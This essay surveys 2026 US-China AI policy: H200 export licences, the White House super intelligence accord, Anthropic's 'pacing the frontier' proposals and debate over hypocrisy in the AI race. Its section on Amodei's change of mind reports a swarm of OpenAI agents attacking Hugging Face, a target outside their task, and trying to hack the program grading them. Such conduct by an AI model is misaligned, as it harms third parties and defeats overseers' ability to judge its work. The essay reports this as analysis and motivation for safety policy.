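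By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 licence applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

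But licensed chips have not necessarily been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

The main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and the companies still had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000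 each. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

The sales have therefore probably reduced the American lead much less than one would expect from the number of licences, because China would not take nearly as many chips as the administration was willing to sell.

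### Protecting the lead or keeping China dependent

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued for strict export controls before a Senate committee. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden adviser, is now head of national security at Anthropic, which has long supported them and competes with Chinese developers. He told the senators that China has plenty of energy and talent but lacks computing power. In 2024 China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers were making roughly a hundred times as many of them. Restricting chips therefore hurts China most, and Chhabra warned against selling China the H200 a few days before Trump allowed the sales.

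Sacks and Nvidia argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they say, those developers will pay Huawei and other Chinese firms to make better ones, and those firms may eventually take customers from Nvidia worldwide. Sacks defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Huang told an interviewer that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

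This defence makes most sense to someone who doesn't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right, China is not about to build AGI, and American companies may as well earn money from Chinese customers and spend it on research. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* similarly states that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the rewards. Chip sales and light regulation both fit this goal, but they fit much less well with Bessent's fear that a Chinese victory would leave no day after tomorrow.

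Chhabra and Alexander both doubt that China would let itself become dependent on American chips. Alexander expects it to use them while developing its own, as it has with other foreign technologies. Beijing turned away most of the H200s that were supposed to make it dependent, which supports their view. Even if China did become dependent, the United States would have limited power in a crisis, because it could stop new deliveries but not switch off the chips it had already sold.

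Some people argue that chip export controls make Chinese developers more efficient, as Graylin does about DeepSeek. Alexander replies that anyone who believes this should welcome strict safety rules for American companies, since the rules would force those companies to be efficient too. Others think a modest American lead is safer than a large one, which might frighten China into a crash programme. Alexander points out that these people can't also reject safety rules on the grounds that the rules might shrink the lead.

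### The rules in late 2026

The administration began tightening its policy in November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang lost his job after allegations about his relationship with the head of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. American authorities suspect her of spying for China. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed she was a spy. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him after eleven days, citing advice from senior levels of the government. Trump said he had "felt very strongly" that Huang should return.

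While Huang was out, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. With the new rule in force since 19 November, the main restrictions are these:

- The government considers applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, but does not allow sales of Blackwell chips.
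- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will pass them on to China. Many sales to American companies there are exempt.

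Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting certain model weights.

Congress may go further. Johnson, who had resisted leading on safety rules because of China, said in November that lawmakers increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The government could still approve H200 sales.

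Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The November rule closes an important loophole. But the administration itself created the largest opening in the controls by licensing the H200, and neither the rule nor the ban on Blackwell sales would reverse that decision.

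### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration has so far preferred voluntary safety commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that these commitments are not legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

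The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The American government now uses one term for both ordinary AI and superintelligence, which could cause trouble in talks with China, since China might accept limits on superintelligence but not on ordinary AI.

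The accord weakens the China argument against regulation. Alexander expected future rules, including outside audits, to add about 1 per cent to training costs. If six leading companies can accept audits voluntarily without losing to China, a law requiring the same audits would probably not make them lose. Companies could still object that a law would expose them to lawsuits or bureaucratic delays, but those objections have little to do with China.

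Voluntary promises are also weakest when companies are competing most closely. Brundage observed that several leading companies already have policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does. A company that fears falling behind could shorten an audit or ignore its findings, and the others would then have a reason to do the same. A law could hold all American companies to the same standard, though it would not bind their Chinese competitors.

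## Anthropic's proposals, 2024 to 2026: keep a lead over China, then use it to slow down

Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the whole industry to slow down. He has also argued since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of China. He reconciles the two positions by arguing that the further ahead a country is, the more time it can give to safety before its rival catches up.

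### A coalition of democracies

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, is about what AI could do for medicine, science and poverty. It also proposes an "entente strategy" for world politics. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by protecting its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing with a stronger opponent.

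The plan needs premise 2, that a lead brings great power, and premise 4, that democracies would use this power better. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei illustrated the power by asking listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. On premise 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI built in democracies will be better for all of humanity. Even if he is right about the systems, a democratic government could still misuse the military superiority they give it.

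In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His objection doesn't depend on what one thinks of democracy. It fits his view of the contest as a "suicide race", since a coalition that can't control AGI can't use it to dominate anyone.

### A lead as time for safety

The entente was mainly a plan for winning, but in the ChinaTalk interview Amodei connected it to safety. Like Aschenbrenner, he suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would dominate them with it. He also agreed that the main argument against American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, was "absolutely correct" in a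 close race.

Amodei expected to need some acceleration, but he preferred export controls because they leave more time for care. He admitted that the plan "may be futile". A law could bind all American companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He was fairly sceptical that the two countries would cooperate, and he told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to find compelling evidence of danger.

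In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thought stopping was unrealistic because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian states would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. But he thought withholding chips from those states could give the democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of it to build AI more carefully.

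He also put a limit on the entente. In The Decoder's summary, democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The magazine Current Affairs found this view of the world far too simple, objecting that Amodei was helping to arm a military under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei's limit partly answers this, since it would rule out, for example, mass surveillance of a democracy's own citizens. But it leaves open who would stop a government that ignored it, and it offers little protection to people in other countries.

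### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. It withdrew this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that nobody could yet reliably measure when a model had become dangerous, and that some of the strongest safeguards were more than one company could implement alone.

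Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay its work if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In its charter, OpenAI makes almost the opposite promise, to stop competing if someone else is about to win. Anthropic's condition follows from the idea that only a leader can slow down without letting someone else take the lead. But each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

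That question soon became practical. In September 2026, Dave Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Amodei himself was warning of catastrophic damage at the time. He has since written that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the company's reasoning in February, since its competitors would presumably continue in that case too.

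### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the fullest explanation of why the company wants a large lead. Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028 and described two ways the contest with China might stand by then.

| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington closes the loopholes in its controls | Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy them legally |
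| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | Most countries use American AI | Cheap Chinese AI spreads quickly |
| Rules for AI | Democracies write them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

The paper's safety argument is that a close race is dangerous because companies test less and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic added that Chinese developers were less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When an American government agency tested models using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but the test results came from the agency.

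Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. But that finding is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that a larger lead makes the leader more careful, which supports Anthropic. Ding has a stronger argument when he says that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic expects China to engage most productively when it is far behind.

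Ding also complains that two scenarios are too few. Neither includes an American company losing control of its own AI. Four months later, Amodei gave an American accident as one of his main reasons for slowing down.

### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Two developments had convinced him. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. Agents in the swarm had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them.

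The attack did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as this one, could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. This was closer to the evidence he had asked for in early 2025, though it pointed to a danger that might grow rather than one that was already catastrophic.

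He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long, and studying them for such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so they can now use the extra time.

"Pacing", as he defines it, means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

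1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the same continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
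3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks that until there is a global agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Bauschard quotes his reason, which is that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thinks Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if those projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily.

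Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If it spends six of those months on safety while China continues at full speed, its lead shrinks to three months. It could do this by stopping for six months or by working at half its usual pace for a year. The table extends the example to longer slowdowns, and to a case where chip controls have slowed China to three-quarters of its usual pace.

| Time the United States spends at half pace | Extra time for safety | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China slows |
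|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | None | 4.5 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | China is 3 months ahead | 3 months |

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. If the United States has a nine-month lead, slowing down for a year would lose it unless something also slowed China, and two years would be too long even then. His plan therefore depends on export controls or an agreement with China, as well as American restraint. It also depends on measuring the lead correctly. In May, Anthropic estimated that the lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. If the lead were really five months, the slowdown in the first row would leave China a month ahead.

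In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues that months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China. Parrack estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If China devoted half of its computing power to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as 1). It could use the remainder for its economy, defences and safety research. Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow the United States much, because accidents, failed training runs and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

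The nine-to-one figure combines American companies, but as Parrack notes, they compete and repeat each other's experiments, while China could pool its chips. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one may do research only about 1.9 times as fast. That would still let a paced American company keep up, as long as nobody steals its models.

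In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This last resort is close to Amodei's plan. They disagree mainly about whether to try a pause first, and the answer depends on how many more years of alignment research are needed, which nobody knows.

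### Part 2 and the "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements on 30 November. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" and control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. He wanted states to be free to set stricter rules, and he opposed any protection from lawsuits for companies that merely complied with the law.

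Amodei also explained that by a "race to the top", Anthropic means trying to show that careful practices are commercially viable, and relying on competition for staff, customers and publicity to make other companies copy them. The phrase sounds like an argument for building AGI first, but he wrote that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

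Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its competitors into both races at once. If the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that is a bad trade. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for being first. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but the record can't show how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

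As a first experiment with speed limits, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short this was. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was closer. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. The waits would then add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Amodei called the promise only "a first small step", and it does establish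 a waiting period that a law could later lengthen.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. In their essay defending competition, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

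Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly a company can use one model to build the next. OpenAI's proposal instead limits how capable the next model may be, so it needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give those words a probability of one in five, for a perplexity of 5. An agreement could set a minimum perplexity and require companies to prove their safeguards before going below it.

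On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then build a far more capable agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Whichever measure the American companies chose, the limits would not slow Chinese developers unless they joined too.

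### Too generous to China, or too hostile?

Leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September proposal within a day, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already publicly opposed slowing down, and Parekh agreed with him. The journalist Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that winning AI means winning everything.

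According to Mowshowitz's summary of Part 2, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the fear of losing against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports the three export control bills that the Senate was attaching to the defence bill. The "gift" objection would be strong against a country that slowed down alone and kept selling its rival chips, but it is weaker against a plan that limits the slowdown to the size of the lead. It regains some force if nobody can measure the lead well.

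Chinese critics read the same plan as an attack. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking Washington to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. Some American critics partly agree. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for a Cold War over AI, and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

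Amodei's position is consistent if chip controls are a way to gain time until an agreement is possible. But he wants to keep the controls while negotiating, and has not said what China would receive in return for slowing down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would have the United States use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling China in exchange for pacing. The threat can help secure a deal only if China can end it by agreeing, so the United States would have to be willing to give up some of the lead Amodei wants to protect.

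### Who sets the pace?

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

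Part 2 partly meets this objection, since Amodei asks Congress to require evaluators and to leave companies open to lawsuits. One argument for voluntary steps is that governments move slowly. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, find that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But until a law passes, Anthropic decides how long to wait and can change its mind, as it did about its 2023 pledge.

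### From a lead to domination

Every version of Amodei's argument assumes that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts this assumption without showing that it's true. One country may have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories. To turn a higher test score into drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard would see a serious advantage if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

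Anthropic does offer such an example: its Claude Mythos Preview model, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American systems. Software also needs no new factory, so the delays Bauschard describes matter less. But defenders can use the same ability. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A few months' lead could therefore decide whether a country repairs its systems before its rival attacks them. That is a good reason not to fall behind, but being open to cyberattack for several months is far from military domination.

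Anthropic claims that, for other weapons, an army could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". In ChinAI, Ding disputes this, citing the history of earlier technologies. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He allows that AI might spread faster if it improves itself, and Amodei believes this self-improvement has begun.

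Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that China might act before the advantage became permanent, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that names Taiwan as a possible target. Both views could be right at different times, because the advantage might provoke an attack while it is still growing, even if it deters attacks later.

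## Is it hypocritical to fear Chinese AGI and race to build an American one?

Amodei fears that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies, and he wants democracies to have that lead instead. American officials take a similar position. Many critics call it hypocritical, but they don't all mean the same thing. Someone who says that nobody can control AGI, and also that an American AGI will protect democracies, has contradictory beliefs. Someone who condemns China for building AGI while building it himself is applying a double standard. Someone who thinks AGI is harmless, and warns people about it only because he profits from their fear, is insincere.

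Critics of the race make four main charges against its supporters: that nobody could control the AGI they want to build, that they seek the power they fear in others, that they profit from their warnings, and that they don't act as if they believe those warnings.

### If nobody can control AGI

The control charge is that it doesn't matter which country builds AGI if nobody can control it. Max Tegmark makes this charge against Amodei's entente in *The Hopium Wars*. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think AI could take over from people, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September 2026 essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as a government's obedient tools when he discusses China.

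Amodei's wording answers part of the hypocrisy charge. He wrote that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. He is describing two possible outcomes, not predicting that both will happen, so he can worry about both without contradicting himself.

His beliefs about American companies are harder to reconcile. In the same passage, he wrote that they "are carefully preventing" these risks. But Amodei wrote the essay partly because of the Hugging Face attack. If American companies can't yet reliably control their agents, he needs another reason to expect them to control much stronger ones.

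A commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote that the main disagreement is whether loss of control is more dangerous than lasting authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those estimates can fear both and still think that beating China is more urgent. Tegmark is accusing his opponents of misplaced confidence more than of contradiction, because he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time and would presumably find the estimate for catastrophe far too low.

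### Seeking the power they fear

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes the domination charge against Amodei, who warns that AI will bring "unimaginable power" and then helps the American military obtain it. Anthropic left itself open to this charge in its May 2026 policy paper, which credited companies in democracies with building the "tools for AI dominance". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi as saying that Americans expect other countries to "do to them what they would do to others".

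Wanting a power that one fears in others is not always a double standard. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin 2008) gives the example of a child with a 7:30 bedtime who complains that the father stays up much later. The father has no double standard, because young children need more sleep. Defenders of an American lead likewise have to name a relevant difference between the two countries, and being "ours" does not count as one. OpenAI's founders found this difficult among themselves. They began by fearing Google, and two years later two of them told Musk that he might become a dictator.

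Someone can avoid the charge of hypocrisy by making only the self-interested argument for racing and accepting that Chinese leaders may reason the same way. But that person can't then condemn China for racing.

### Profiting from the warning

Some critics accuse American AI companies of acting out of self-interest. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi's newspaper that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, another trade researcher, called the American warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Current Affairs makes nearly the opposite complaint, that an arms race will be very profitable for Anthropic.

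American AI companies gain from the China argument, and several have paid to spread it. But if critics treat both calls to race and calls to slow down as proof of greed, nothing a company could say would count in its favour. The accusers have interests too, since Chinese companies would benefit if Americans slowed down without tightening chip controls.

When a warning may be self-interested, it makes sense to check whether people without the same interest also give it. Tegmark, who notes that the tobacco and oil industries also produced creative arguments against regulation, points to academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also warn of losing control of AI. Some former employees of AI companies risked their stock options to give the same warning. The claim that China is racing to AGI has less independent support, because many specialists on China doubt that its government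 is doing so. The charge of self-interest therefore weakens the warning about China more than the warning about AI.

### Acting on the alarm

Chris Hyams made the conduct charge when he noted that the administration that was warning about China had also reopened chip sales to it. Anthropic also faces a version of the charge. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January 2026 essay, complains that the world is about to take a path "likely to kill literally everyone" while the responsible company hopes for only slight moderation.

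People can fail to act on their words without being hypocrites. Isserow and Klein point out that they may have changed their minds or given in to temptation. Aikin adds that the conduct should be habitual and close in time to the words. On his account, an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago is not a hypocrite. Amodei's support for "scaling quickly" in 2024 is likewise poor evidence that his 2026 call to slow down is hypocritical, since he has explained what changed his mind.

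Anthropic's present conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. The company still trains some of the most capable models, and the 14-day wait it has promised is short. But its restrictions on China presumably cost it some sales. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that since September 2025 these restrictions had gone further than those of any other leading AI company.

The administration can't claim a change of mind in the same way, because it was approving chip exports during the months when Bessent was warning about a Chinese victory.

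### What hypocrisy proves and what it costs

Even if one of these charges of hypocrisy is right, the warning may still be true. In another of Aikin's examples, a father tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive, and the son replies that his father smokes too. If the son concludes that smoking is safe, he commits the tu quoque (Latin for "you too") fallacy. Likewise, American hypocrisy could not make Chinese AGI safe or show that China isn't racing. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, summarizes the traditional view that such replies are legitimate requests for coherence but not good arguments.

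Hypocrisy can still affect how much we should believe. Aikin argues that if we accept a claim on someone's authority, we need that person to be sincere. If American officials had only Altman's word in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", his motives mattered a great deal. By contrast, anyone can check Fearon's reasoning about nuclear deterrence without trusting him. Hypocrisy may also be evidence that a proposal is impractical. Anthropic's withdrawal of its 2023 pledge suggests that a company can't easily hold back alone, though it doesn't show that safeguards are unnecessary.

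A hypocrite may also lose the standing to blame other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's view that blame "carries with it a kind of practical commitment to critical self-scrutiny". Blame is unpleasant, and everyone has an interest in avoiding it. Hypocrites expose others to blame while protecting themselves, so they treat their own interest as more important than other people's. Wallace thinks this violates the equal standing of people.

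Suppose an American official accuses China of risking humanity's future by building AGI, but never asks whether American companies are doing the same. On Wallace's account, Chinese officials could fairly answer, "Who are you to blame us?", even if the accusation were true. The American could regain the standing to blame China without having a perfect record. Fritz and Miller (2021) argue in *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing* that people who are willing to blame themselves equally for similar faults are plausibly not hypocrites. Amodei comes closer to this than most, since he wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

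Other philosophers think hypocrites lose the standing to blame others because they aren't committed to the rule they enforce. In Patrick Todd's version, commitment requires at least some motivation to follow the rule oneself. On that view, a company's willingness to delay its own models matters more than its self-criticism.

A country could also lose its standing to criticise a rival by being complicit in what the rival does. One reply the philosopher G. A. Cohen listed for people whose accuser is involved in their wrongdoing is "you left me with no reasonable alternative". If American racing pushed China into a crash programme, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, Chinese officials could say much the same.

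Some philosophers deny that hypocrites lose the standing to blame others, and suspect that "who are you to blame me?" is often a way to avoid the question. *Hypocrisy* (2021), a university handout on Wallace's paper, asks why people shouldn't welcome criticism as a chance to improve. This objection is strong when the stakes are this high. If a Chinese laboratory had skipped vital safety tests, everyone would need it to respond to criticism, however badly American laboratories had behaved.

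Wallace also distinguishes criticism from exhortation. In the handout's example, someone who flies and drives can still urge others to join them in giving up both to protect the environment. A proposal that both countries slow down is an exhortation of this kind, so even someone who has taken part in the race can make it. Most people who call for a pause are proposing this. Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme organisation calling for a pause, mainly wants an international one under a treaty that China would also sign.

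Hypocrisy would do more damage in the negotiations over such a treaty. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why the United States lets its companies build AGI with so few legal limits if it thinks AGI might kill everyone. They might conclude that Americans don't believe their own warnings and only want to hold China back, which is how Ma already interprets them. Inspections would reduce the need for trust. A binding American safety law would also help if Congress passed it before the talks, because the United States would already be following limits that it wanted China to accept.

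### The nuclear comparison

Countries without nuclear weapons have complained of a similar double standard for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, they agreed not to build the bomb, and the nuclear powers agreed to work in good faith towards disarmament. Fourie (2026), in *Nuclear Hypocrisy*, argues that the nuclear powers have not honoured the deal, and calls the treaty's 2026 review conference a "theatre of great-power hypocrisy". Alvin Botes, a deputy foreign minister of South Africa, uses the phrase "nuclear apartheid" in *The UN's 80-year struggle with nuclear weapons hypocrisy* (2025). South Africa has unusual standing to complain because it built six bombs and then dismantled them.

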